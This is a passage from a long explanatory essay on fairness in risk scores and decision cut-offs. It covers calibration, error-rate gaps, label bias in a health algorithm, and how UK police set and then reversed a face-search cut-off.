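The first dataset covers intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The score predicts whether a patient will die in hospital or stay in intensive care for more than ten days, and the half with the highest scores remain in the most acute unit. The background facts are sex, age and chronic illness. The indirect path runs through the admission diagnosis and measures of how ill the patient is. Along the direct path, African American patients were less likely than White patients to be selected, and rounding added to the difference. The rounding effect was large for only a small minority of patients, and the researchers suggest that the hospital look at those patients more closely.

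The results for the other two paths are harder to interpret. Plecko and Bareinboim report negative effects and conclude that these paths made African American patients more likely to be selected. But under their own definitions, which they follow in the census application, a negative effect means that the paths made these patients less likely to be selected.

For COMPAS, the researchers compared White and non-White defendants in Broward County, using a cut-off of a 50% risk of reoffending within two years. They treated age and gender as background facts, and the indirect path ran through juvenile offences, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. In the scenario, a court has accepted the indirect and confounded paths as business necessity. Race had no statistically significant direct effect on reoffending but did have one on the score, so the system failed the audit. The confounded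 effect on the score did not differ significantly from the confounded effect on reoffending. The indirect effect was smaller for the score than for reoffending. The researchers are not concerned by this, although their definition requires the two to be equal.

Rounding added substantially to the group difference along all three paths. Its contribution along the direct path was another violation. Along the other two, the conclusion depends on whether the court meant weak or strong necessity, which the court had not specified.

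The third application uses 2018 US census data on government employees. The score predicts whether someone earns more than the median salary of $50,000, and an imagined department gives a starting bonus to everyone with a score above 0.5. The direct effect of gender made men more likely to get the bonus, and both the scores and the rounding contributed to it. The indirect effect, through family status, education and work, also favoured men, but the part due to rounding was not statistically significant, and neither were the confounded effects. In the scenario, investigators then require the department to remove the direct effect of rounding. This would stop the cut-off from widening the gender gap, but gender would still directly affect the scores.

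### How much the scores matter

The hiring case is extreme because everyone in a group has the same score, so a tiny difference between the groups puts all the men on one side of the cut-off and all the women on the other. If women's scores were instead spread evenly from 0.39 to 0.59 and men's from 0.41 to 0.61, the same cut-off would select 45% of women and 55% of men, a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 100. If the scores were spread evenly over 0.3 on either side of each group's average, the gap would be about 3 points.

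The main example shows the effect of better information at two cut-offs. In the first row of the table, each person's score is their group's base rate, and the last row assumes perfect prediction.

| Scores | Gap at cut-off 0.5 | Added by rounding | Gap at cut-off 0.7 | Added by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group base rates | 100 points | +80 | 0 points | −20 |
| Main example | 40 points | +20 | 15 points | −5 |
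| Perfect prediction | 20 points | 0 | 20 points | 0 |

Better information reduces the rounding part at both cut-offs. At 0.7, this widens the gap in selection rates, because rounding had been offsetting part of the difference in base rates.

An earlier result supports the same conclusion for the direct path. In *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2018) calculated a limit on the size of the direct effect when a cut-off turns scores into decisions. They assumed that scores are normally distributed among people with the same group and recorded qualifications, that the standard deviation is the same in both groups, and that the cut-off is at or above every average. The limit falls as the standard deviation rises. By their argument, if the average scores differ by 0.02, the selection rates can differ by at most 8 percentage points when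 the standard deviation is 0.1 and by at most 4 when it is 0.2.

Learning more about one group than the other can have the opposite effect. Suppose groups C and D both have a base rate of 0.5, and a lender gives everyone that score. With a cut-off of 0.7, nobody gets a yes. If the lender then learns enough to give half of C a score of 0.8, but half of D a score of only 0.6, half of C gets a yes and nobody in D does. The base rates are equal, so the entire 50-percentage-point gap comes from rounding.

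### Limited places and the choice of benchmark

The method treats the difference in base rates as neutral and attributes any departure from it to the cut-off. That makes sense in the hiring case, where the base rates are the shares of women and men the company hired in the past. It makes less sense for lung screening, where the programme deliberately scans far more people than will develop cancer, and there is no obvious reason for the gap in scans to equal the gap in cancers.

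An institution with limited places has to turn scores into yes-or-no decisions. Suppose it has 250 places for the 2,000 people in A and B, 800 of whom have the outcome. The overall selection rate is 12.5% and the overall base rate is 40%, so the average margin complement is −0.275 whoever gets the places. The institution can only choose how to divide this shortfall between the groups.

Taking the highest scores gives 200 places to A and 50 to B, a gap of 15 points in selection rates. Suppose the whole difference in scores runs along a path that weak business necessity covers. Rounding must then neither widen nor narrow the gap, so the gap in selection rates would have to be 20 points, with 225 places for A and 25 for B. The institution would have to take 25 places from people in B with a score of 0.8 and give them to people in A with a score of 0.6. Here, weak necessity's ban on narrowing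 the gap would hurt the group that already gets fewer places.

### The diagram is an assumption

Anyone with the scores and decisions can calculate the simple split, but the causal version also depends on a diagram that the data cannot fully confirm. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) reports a general criticism by the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who argues that causal methods bring conceptual clarity but need assumptions that researchers cannot really support when they make predictions from many variables in observational data. Plecko and Bareinboim acknowledge that their diagram is a limitation and suggest calculating a range for each effect when the diagram's assumptions are in doubt.

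If an important factor is missing from the records, its influence can look like a direct effect. In the COMPAS data, for example, race might be linked to the score through some part of a defendant's history that the dataset leaves out. The audit would then report a direct effect of race even if the score never used race.

The analyst also has to decide when group membership starts to matter. In a hiring example from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an analysis of gender could start when the employer reads the application, at the interview or at the final decision, or it could go back to gender's effect on college education. In the PhD example, an analyst who starts at the application would treat the degree as a background fact, so the 10 points that run through the PhD would move from the indirect path to the confounded one. An auditor could then reach a different conclusion about the same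 decisions.

### Do simplified rules always harm the disadvantaged group?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue more broadly against simplification. In their model, an institution ranks applicants by a true value, such as future productivity, and admits a fixed share from the top. A simplified rule puts applicants with different values into one cell and treats each as having the cell's average value. The researchers judge a rule by the average value of the people it admits and the share who come from the disadvantaged group.

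They prove that every rule of a certain kind can be improved. Another rule does at least as well on both measures whatever share the institution admits, and strictly better on both for some share. The theorem has several conditions:

- Applicants with the same features have the same true value, whichever group they belong to.
- The higher the value, the larger the advantaged group's numbers relative to the disadvantaged group's. This is a strict version of the monotone likelihood ratio condition.
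- No two different sets of applicants happen to have exactly the same average value.
- In each cell, the feature combinations from one group include all of those from the other.

The second condition requires more than a difference in averages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which the disadvantaged group has a lower average value, 0.174 compared with 0.182, but a simple rule cannot be improved.

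A single cut-off creates two cells, one for yes and one for no. If the cut-off ignores group membership, each cell contains the same feature combinations from both groups, which meets the last condition. The theorem then applies wherever the other conditions hold. It does not apply to the hiring case, because gender itself changes the probability there. The main example also breaks the second condition, because the ratio of A to B falls from 6 to 4 at the highest score. But the proof uses that condition only when every cell with mixed values contains a single group, so the improvement is still possible.

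Suppose an institution says yes to the 600 people in A and B with scores of at least 0.5, but has only 200 places. If it knows only who got a yes, it has to choose by lottery. On average, 68% of the people admitted will have the outcome and 17% will come from B. If it also knows the scores, it could admit the 50 people from B with a score of 0.8 and fill the other 150 places by lottery. Then, on average, 70% would have the outcome and 32% would come from B.

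This improvement is possible only because the places run out partway through a cell. If the institution has 600 places, the cut-off already selects the 600 people with the highest scores, and no other choice can raise the average. The theorem applies when someone later has to choose among people with the same decision and no longer has their scores, so it is not an argument against the cut-off at its own selection rate. The institution must also use group membership to get the improvement, as it does in the proof when a cell contains the same features from both groups.

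Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second theorem is that, under the same conditions, any simplification that ignores groups creates an incentive to use group membership against the disadvantaged group. Suppose applicants from under-resourced schools are less likely to write strong admissions essays. If a college stops reading the essays, it gains a reason to mark those applicants down for their background.

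In the main example, someone who sees only the decisions has a similar reason to consider group membership. With a cut-off of 0.5, 32% of the people in A who get a no have the outcome, compared with 26% in B, even though people with the same score have the same risk in both groups. Among people who get a yes, the rate is lower in A (68%) than in B (70%).

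## What calibration guarantees and what it leaves out

Calibration within groups guarantees that a score means the same thing in every group. If two people in the main example both score 0.6, an official who learns that one is in group A and the other in group B has no reason to change either estimate.

COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10 and take no account of sex, are not calibrated within each sex. In the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A court that detained everyone with a score of 7 or higher would hold some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men to avoid this problem. A model may need to use group membership to be calibrated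 within groups, even if the cut-off is the same for everyone.

Scholars disagree about how much the guarantee matters. One view is that it mainly concerns what an official should believe about people, not how the official should treat them. Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, reply that when a score means different things for different groups, it can also lead to wrongful discrimination, but only in some settings. They describe a recommendation system in which such scores discriminate against one group, and a second case in which they do not.

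Loi and Heitz, much like Camp, require only that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel also use this weaker condition, and point out that a score of one minus the true probability would meet it, even though it would give the highest scores to the people least likely to have the outcome.

### Why a yes means different things in different groups

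Even the stronger guarantee covers only the scores. In the main example, a yes means something different in A than in B, and so does a no. The meaning of each answer is the average score on its side of the cut-off, which depends on how many people in the group have each score.

| Cut-off 0.5 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a yes: share at 0.6 and at 0.8 | 60% and 40% | 50% and 50% |
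| Positive predictive value | 68% | 70% |
| People with a no: share at 0.2 and at 0.4 | 40% and 60% | 72% and 28% |
| False omission rate | 32% | 25.6% |

Most people rejected in group B score far below the cut-off, while most people rejected in group A score just below it. Turning the scores into yes-or-no decisions discards this difference.

*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) proves that no decision rule can equalise positive predictive value, the share of yes decisions that are correct, across groups for every set of calibrated scores. This holds even for rules that use group membership and lotteries as well as the score.

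In their counterexample, as in the hiring case, everyone's score is their group's base rate. Whichever women and men the company hires, the positive predictive value will be 49% for women and 51% for men. The company can avoid the difference only by hiring nobody from one of the groups.

Canetti and colleagues call this example "somewhat contrived". They get better results when the same scores occur in every group, as they do in A and B. If only people with the highest score get a yes, a single cut-off then equalises positive predictive values. With a cut-off of 0.7, everyone in A or B who gets a yes has a score of 0.8, so the positive predictive value is 80% in both groups. But the false omission rate is 42.5% in A and 27.4% in B, a difference of 15 percentage points instead of 6.

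For some calibrated scores, a single cut-off gives two groups the same positive predictive value only when the top score alone gets a yes. Canetti and colleagues give an example in which ten scores are equally common in one group, while higher scores are more common in the other. Any lower cut-off gives the second group a higher positive predictive value.

If the same scores occur in every group, separate cut-offs can equalise either the positive predictive value or the false omission rate, but not always both. Groups C and D, whose scores differ, help to explain why. Half of C has a score of 0.2 and half 0.8, while half of D has 0.4 and half 0.6. The positive predictive value in D is at most 60%. To bring C down to 60%, a lender would have to approve everyone at 0.8 and a randomly chosen half of those at 0.2. Everyone rejected in C would then have a score of 0.2, so the false omission rate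 would be 20%. In D it is at least 40% wherever the cut-off is. Canetti and colleagues prove that the same conflict can arise between groups that share all their scores.

Other kinds of rule can sometimes restore predictive parity. Benger and Ligett give an algorithm that uses group membership to do this, and Canetti and colleagues do it by passing some cases to another decision-maker.

Many risk tools report categories such as "low", "medium" and "high", which causes a similar problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that if a developer uses the same boundaries for everyone, each category will usually have a different average risk in each group. The developer could adjust the boundaries until the averages match, but the categories might then hide unequal treatment. In their example, the average risk in the "high" category is the same for both groups, but the boundary is lower for one group.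 A court that detained everyone in the category would hold some members of that group while releasing equally risky members of the other.

### The accounting identity

Calibration also leaves room for *imbalance*, which means that people with the same outcome have different average scores in different groups. Written out for groups A and B, the identity from Elzayn and Goldin is:

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (A's share of people with the outcome − A's share of people without it).

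Miscalibration is measured among people with the same score, as the rate of the outcome in A minus the rate in B. Imbalance is measured separately among people with the outcome and people without it, as A's average score minus B's. Each difference is multiplied by a weight, and the results are added together. The weight is the share of the whole population in that set of people, multiplied by A's share of the set and by B's share of the set. A difference therefore counts most when the set is large and includes many people from both groups.

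In the main example, miscalibration is zero. The imbalance has two parts:

- People without the outcome are 60% of the population, and 41.7% of them are in A. The weight is 0.6 × 0.417 × 0.583 = 0.146. The difference in average scores is 0.153, which contributes 0.0223.
- People with the outcome are 40% of the population, and 62.5% of them are in A. The weight is 0.4 × 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.094. The difference in average scores is 0.197, which contributes 0.0185.

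These add up to 0.0408, which matches the earlier figure of about 0.041 from the right-hand side. Elzayn and Goldin call this sum the "total unfairness budget".

The identity also applies to yes-or-no decisions. With a cut-off of 0.5, 410 of the 600 people who get a yes have the outcome, as do 390 of the 1,400 who get a no, so we can treat a yes as a score of 0.683 and a no as a score of 0.279. These two scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, which is enough for the identity to hold, but not within each group. The total is now 0.0428, of which 0.0095 is miscalibration and 0.0333 is imbalance.

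The cut-off has thus turned part of the imbalance into miscalibration and made the total slightly larger. A's shares of the people with and without the outcome have not changed, so the increase must come from the mean squared error. For a score that is calibrated overall,

mean squared error = variance of the outcome − variance of the score.

The variance of the outcome is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, whatever the scores are. The original scores have a variance of 0.044, which leaves an error of 0.196. The cut-off gives everyone above it one value and everyone below it another, which reduces the variance of the scores to 0.034 and raises the error to 0.206. Replacing different scores with their average always reduces their variance, so discarding information this way always raises the total error when base rates differ.

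The table compares the main example with two cases in which the institution knows even less.

| What the institution uses | Miscalibration | Imbalance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original scores | 0 | 0.0408 | 0.0408 |
| Only the yes or no at 0.5 | 0.0095 | 0.0333 | 0.0428 |
| Each group's base rate | 0 | 0.0479 | 0.0479 |
| The same score, 0.4, for everyone | 0.0500 | 0 | 0.0500 |

Giving everyone a score of 0.4 removes all imbalance, but that score then means a 50% chance in A and a 30% chance in B. The total of 0.05 is the largest possible for these groups. For any better score, the total is 0.05 times the share of the outcome's variance that the score doesn't explain. That share is 82% for the original scores and 86% for the decisions.

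### What a smaller total means

Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are better seen as complements than as conflicting goals. This is true of the total, but not of every difference that contributes to it. When Corbett-Davies and Goel made the scores of Black defendants less informative, the gap in false positive rates closed, even though, by the identity, the total for the scores must have risen.

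Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out, as Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge. This happened with the scores of groups C and D, and it happens again with the decisions about them. With a cut-off of 0.7, the total is still zero, but the imbalance is +0.05 and the miscalibration is −0.05, each larger in magnitude than the total in the main example. Anyone using the identity to compare systems should therefore look at the separate parts as well as the sum.

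Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on four standard datasets, comparing groups by race in COMPAS, by sex in income data from the US census, and by age in German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing records. They trained four types of model, starting with one input and adding more, and recalibrated each model for the whole population. The measured totals closely followed the formula. As the models became more accurate, the totals moved towards zero, but the relative sizes of miscalibration and imbalance changed, and some of the differences changed direction.

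The close fit is expected, since the identity is a theorem and only estimation error could make the results depart from it. The second experiment is more informative because it tested methods that developers use to make models fairer, taken from two public software libraries, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one kind of difference tended to increase another. They also tended to make the predictions less accurate, which raised the total.

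The researchers then trained models with a penalty for imbalance. As they increased the penalty, imbalance fell, but miscalibration and the total rose. They also penalised imbalance only among people with the outcome. In some datasets, this reduced imbalance among people without the outcome as well. In the COMPAS data, it reversed the sign of that imbalance.

The link with accuracy is weaker when the outcome is a quantity, such as a patient's medical costs, instead of a yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin show that a more accurate prediction can then have a larger total. An imperfect prediction can even have neither miscalibration nor imbalance when the groups have different averages. In their example, the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the model has information only on whether it is above one half. The model predicts 0.75 if it is and 0.25 if not. One group makes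 up 90% of the people in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, but within each half the outcome is unrelated to group. People with the same prediction therefore have the same average outcome in both groups, and people with the same outcome get the same prediction.

### Calibrated scores that ignore useful facts

A score can be calibrated within every group even if the institution ignores most of what it could know about each person. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants. It scores everyone by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and White applicants from the same neighbourhood repay equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups. If Black applicants mostly live in neighbourhoods with more defaults, the bank can use these scores to refuse nearly all of them.

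An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants live in two neighbourhoods, North and South. North has 200 of the Black applicants and 800 of the White applicants, and South has the other 800 Black and 200 White applicants. Some applicants are reliable and have a 95% chance of repaying a loan, while the rest have a 45% chance. In North, 90% of applicants of either race are reliable, and in South, 60% are, so 90% of applicants in North and 75% in South would repay.

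The bank accepts an applicant when the probability of repayment is at least 0.83, the cut-off from the earlier lending example. If it knows only the neighbourhood, it accepts everyone in North and nobody in South. If it also uses credit records that identify the reliable applicants, it accepts them wherever they live.

| Applicants accepted | Neighbourhood alone | Credit records too |
|---|---|---|
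| Black, out of 1,000 | 200 | 660 |
| White, out of 1,000 | 800 | 840 |

Both sets of scores are calibrated within both groups. When the bank uses neighbourhood alone, it refuses 480 reliable Black applicants and 120 reliable White ones, and the gap in selection rates is 60 percentage points, compared with 18 when it uses credit records.

The bank also loses money by ignoring the records. If each repaid loan earns 1 unit and each default costs 5, its expected profit is 400 units without the records and 1,050 with them. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore regard the policy as discrimination in the economist's sense of giving up profit to avoid dealing with a group. They compare it to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people because of where they live. But they add that an inexperienced developer could accidentally produce the same scores by leaving out important facts.

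More generally, merging low-risk and high-risk members of a group, as Corbett-Davies and Goel did with the Black defendants' scores, keeps the scores calibrated but moves them towards the group's average. The group loses if that average is on the unfavourable side of the cut-off, as it is for Black applicants here, and gains if it is on the favourable side. If White defendants' average risk was below the cut-off for detention, a court could favour them by giving them all that average as their score, so that even the high-risk ones would not be detained.

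### Calibrated for the wrong outcome

A score is calibrated to the outcome an institution records, which may not be the outcome it cares about. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients with complex health needs for extra nursing help and appointments. The algorithm predicts how much a patient's care will cost, and health systems treat this as a guide to how ill the patient will be.

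The researchers examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would benefit the patients.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to qualify under the same cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

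The cause was the choice of cost as the outcome to predict. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average, but their care cost only 12% more. They had fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. A score that predicted these costs perfectly would still underestimate how much care Black patients needed. An auditor who checked only whether patients with the same score later had similar costs could easily miss the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results.

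More information improved the bank's decisions in the lending example, but it can make decisions worse when a score predicts the wrong outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) found this in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* when they re-examined the health programme. They trained two models to predict future costs, using a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used 150 facts about each patient, including past costs, race, sex and age. The other used only 128 facts about current health.

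They then tested how well each model identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size they considered, the smaller model identified more of these patients and enrolled more Black patients. Past costs and demographic details helped the larger model predict spending, but this made it rank patients who would be expensive above patients who would be ill.

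Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also give a condition under which leaving out a fact helps. Among people who are alike in every other recorded respect, the fact must be linked to the recorded outcome in one direction and to the real outcome in the other. Their proof also assumes that the prediction changes linearly with the fact. If the recorded outcome differs from the real one only by random error unrelated to the facts, more information still helps.

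Their main example is predicting crime from arrests. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences, and so may be less likely to offend again. But heavy policing makes a new arrest more likely. A model trained on arrests would therefore give this person the higher score, even if the other person was more likely to commit a crime.

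Nobody has complete records of offending, so it is hard to establish whether this happens in practice. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated future offences for 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, under different assumptions about the effect of neighbourhood. Leaving out neighbourhood improved the predictions when the simulation assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others with the same age and arrest record, and worsened them when it assumed they were sufficiently more likely to offend. Arrest data alone cannot show which assumption is right.

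## How the position of the cut-off changes the gap

The error rates given so far for groups A and B come from a cut-off of 0.5. Moving the cut-off changes the rates in both groups, but by different amounts.

| Cut-off | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Gap | False negative rate, A | False negative rate, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 68% | 25.7% | 42.3 points | 8% | 43.3% | 35.3 points |
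| 0.5 | 32% | 4.3% | 27.7 points | 32% | 76.7% | 44.7 points |
| 0.7 | 8% | 1.4% | 6.6 points | 68% | 86.7% | 18.7 points |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 shrinks the gap in false negative rates by about 9 points and widens the gap in false positive rates by about 15. The change affects only the 550 people with a score of 0.4, who now get a yes. They make up 36% of the people without the outcome in A but 21% in B, so the false positive rate rises more in A. They also make up 24% of the people with the outcome in A and 33% in B, so the false negative rate falls more in B.

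The base rates determine when such a trade happens. Let f(s) be the share of a group's members who have score s, and p the group's base rate. If the scores are calibrated, people at s make up f(s) × (1 − s)/(1 − p) of those without the outcome and f(s) × s/p of those with it. Comparing these shares between the groups shows that moving the cut-off past s narrows one gap and widens the other if f_A(s)/f_B(s) lies between

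(1 − p_A)/(1 − p_B) and p_A/p_B.

For A and B, the limits are 0.71 and 1.67. The ratio at a score of 0.4 is 1.2, which is inside them.

The ratio is 6 at a score of 0.6, so raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 narrows both error-rate gaps. But most people with the outcome in each group then get a no, and the gap in false omission rates grows. With a cut-off above 0.8, everyone would get a no, so both error-rate gaps would disappear but the scores would be useless.

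As with selection rates, the gap in false positive rates can shrink in percentage points but grow as a ratio. A person without the outcome is 2.6 times as likely to get a yes in group A as in group B when the cut-off is 0.3, and 5.6 times as likely when it is 0.7.

### A face-matching study with arbitrary groups

In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) tested a range of cut-offs on a face-verification model. The model scores how similar two photographs are, and the cut-off determines whether they count as the same person. The photographs had no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names (A to F, G to L, M to R and S to Z). As the cut-off rose, the largest accuracy gap between these groups fell from about 17 percentage points to about 7. Differences in false positive rates also fell, while differences in false negative rates stayed low.

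The result suggests that an auditor could report a large or a modest disparity for the same model, depending on the cut-off. It is also a reason to be cautious about small samples, because there is no obvious reason for a model to work better on people whose names start with A than on those whose names start with S.

However, the printed figures are inconsistent and should be treated with caution. At one cut-off, Alsayed gives the first group a false positive rate of 5%, a false negative rate of 3% and an accuracy of 90%, but with those error rates the accuracy would have to be between 95% and 97%. The figures for the other three groups have the same problem.

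### Police face searches in the UK

In 2024, UK police raised the cut-off on a national face-search system to reduce bias, then reversed the decision a month later. Officers use the system when they have an image of an unknown person, often from CCTV or a phone. Software compares the image with custody photographs, gives each a similarity score, and lists the best matches above the cut-off. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the database holds about 19 million photographs, and police search it around 25,000 times a month. A trained operator examines the list, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms. Both are supposed to look for other evidence before anyone acts on a match.

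The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the software, which comes from Cognitec. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes tests with photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. The reference set had about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly between women and men and between Asian, Black and White people. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the reference set and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph was not.

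With no cut-off, the software put the right photograph first in all but three searches for people in the set. But it also returns matches when the person is absent, and all of them are wrong. The cut-off is meant to prevent this. The next table shows the share of searches for absent people that returned someone (false positives) and the share of searches for people in the set that missed them (false negatives).

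| Cut-off | False positives: White | Asian | Black | False negatives: White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 13.1% |

At 0.80, the groups differ mainly in false positives. At 0.90 there are no false positives, but the software misses Black people more often than White people, and White people more often than Asian people. These differences are statistically significant. On these figures 0.85 looks like the best compromise, since false positives are rare in every group and their rates do not differ significantly between groups.

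The figures for ethnic groups combine women and men, whose rates differ greatly. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women. The rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for White women. At 0.70, it was less than five times as high, at 71.6% against 14.9%, but many more Black women would receive false positives.

A false positive harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person the police are searching for. The two usually belong to the same demographic group. The laboratory therefore estimated who would appear in false matches if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as the people police arrest. With a cut-off of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked false matches, compared with 37% if police searched for all six groups equally often. The laboratory concludes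 that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

Even so, Black women account for only about 1% of the arrests in the figures the laboratory used, so 9% is far more than their share. Part of the excess may come from the test's reference set, which had as many photographs of Black women as of White men. The police database is unlikely to have the same balance.

### Why police reversed the change

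Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used police documents to reconstruct a decision about the software's cut-off. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher cut-off, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

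In every 100 searches, about 42 that would have produced a possible match no longer did. How many of those matches were correct cannot be worked out from the drop alone. In the laboratory, raising the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of the correct matches, which would suggest that most of the matches police lost were false. But police may have lost a much larger share of the correct matches, because the laboratory used generally good photographs of volunteers, while a blurred CCTV image can get a low score even against a photograph of the right person. Police would have had to follow up a sample of the lost matches to find out.

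The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which cut-off police now use. The *Summary* puts the chance of finding a person who is in the database at over 99% at the operational setting, and in the laboratory's tests the software reached 99% only at cut-offs of about 0.80 or below. This suggests that police use a cut-off in that range, where the tests found large differences in false positives.

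The actual rates are probably different, because the police database is about 100 times the size of the test set. Each extra photograph is another chance for a stranger to score above the cut-off, so false positives should be more common in a real search than in a test with the same cut-off.

### The 2026 inspection and the replacement system

The Home Office published the test results in December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned about the bias only the week before. Its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces were using the system.

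The inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. They also found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and some did too little checking before acting on one. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Some users searched with blurred images or images containing several faces.

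These findings weaken the argument that human checks make the choice of cut-off less important. An operator who examines every match carefully can remove many false ones, but if officers treat a match as evidence, more false matches put more innocent people under investigation.

The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. If the 74% measures the same thing as the 56% and 14% from 2024, police now get possible matches more often than they did before they raised the cut-off.

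A replacement algorithm from Idemia could remove much of the problem. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* says that, in the laboratory's tests, the algorithm found everyone who was in the reference set and returned no false matches, for every group, at any cut-off between 3052 and 3981. If every correct match scores higher than every false one, any cut-off between them gives no errors and therefore no gap. It is less certain whether this will also be true of poor CCTV images.

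The Home Office had expected the replacement to be in use in 2026. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published that November, gave 2027 as the date for forces to start adopting it. The government also plans to require independent testing for bias and to create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force using the technology. A testing rule would need to specify the cut-off, because otherwise a supplier could pass the test at 0.90 and a force could use the same software at 0.70.

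### What similarity scores can show

A similarity score is not a calibrated probability. A Cognitec score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that two photographs show the same person, and Idemia's scores run into the thousands. The laboratory warns that cut-offs for different algorithms are not directly comparable.

The same Cognitec score also indicates a different chance of a correct match for different groups. Suppose half of all searches are for someone in the database. Based on the test results for a cut-off of 0.70, when the software returned anyone, the list would include the right person about 90% of the time for White people and about 66% of the time for Black people.

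The police case shows that the position of a cut-off determines which errors occur and who suffers them, and that an institution may give up a fairer cut-off when that cut-off produces fewer results. The case is not evidence that calibrated scores produce unequal errors, since the gap arises at least partly because the software is worse at telling people apart in some groups.

### Who sets the cut-off, and on what grounds

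When places are limited, the budget often sets the cut-off. In the main example, an institution with 250 places would use a cut-off of 0.7, one with 600 would use 0.5, and one with 1,150 would use 0.3. If funding rises to cover 600 places instead of 250, the gap in false positive rates grows from 6.6 points to 27.7, although nobody has changed the scores or treated either group differently. The hospital that selected patients above the 97th percentile had also, in effect, fixed the number of places first.

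Other institutions choose a cut-off by weighing the losses from each kind of mistake, as in the cost-minimising formula, so the cut-off depends on whose losses they count. The bank in the earlier example lost 5 units on a default and 1 unit when it refused a reliable customer, so its cut-off was 5/(5 + 1), or about 0.83. If the refused customer also loses 2 units, the total loss from a wrong refusal is 3 units, and the cut-off falls to 5/(5 + 3), or about 0.63. The bank has no commercial reason to include the customer's loss. Police forces had a similar incentive, since losing leads affected them directly while most of the harm from false matches fell on the people wrongly matched.

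In medicine, expert panels often set cut-offs for a whole country. They weigh the expected benefits of treatment or screening against its harms, and sometimes consider capacity. In 2013, one such panel, the US Preventive Services Task Force, recommended annual lung scans for people aged 55 to 80 who had at least 30 pack-years of smoking (a pack-year is a pack a day for a year) and had smoked within the past 15 years.

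*Evaluation of USPSTF Lung Cancer Screening Guidelines Among African American Adult Smokers* (Aldrich et al., 2019) applied these criteria to 48,364 people in the southern United States who had smoked. The error rates in the last two rows are calculated from its counts.

| 2013 criteria | African American | White |
|---|---|---|
| People who had smoked | 32,463 | 15,901 |
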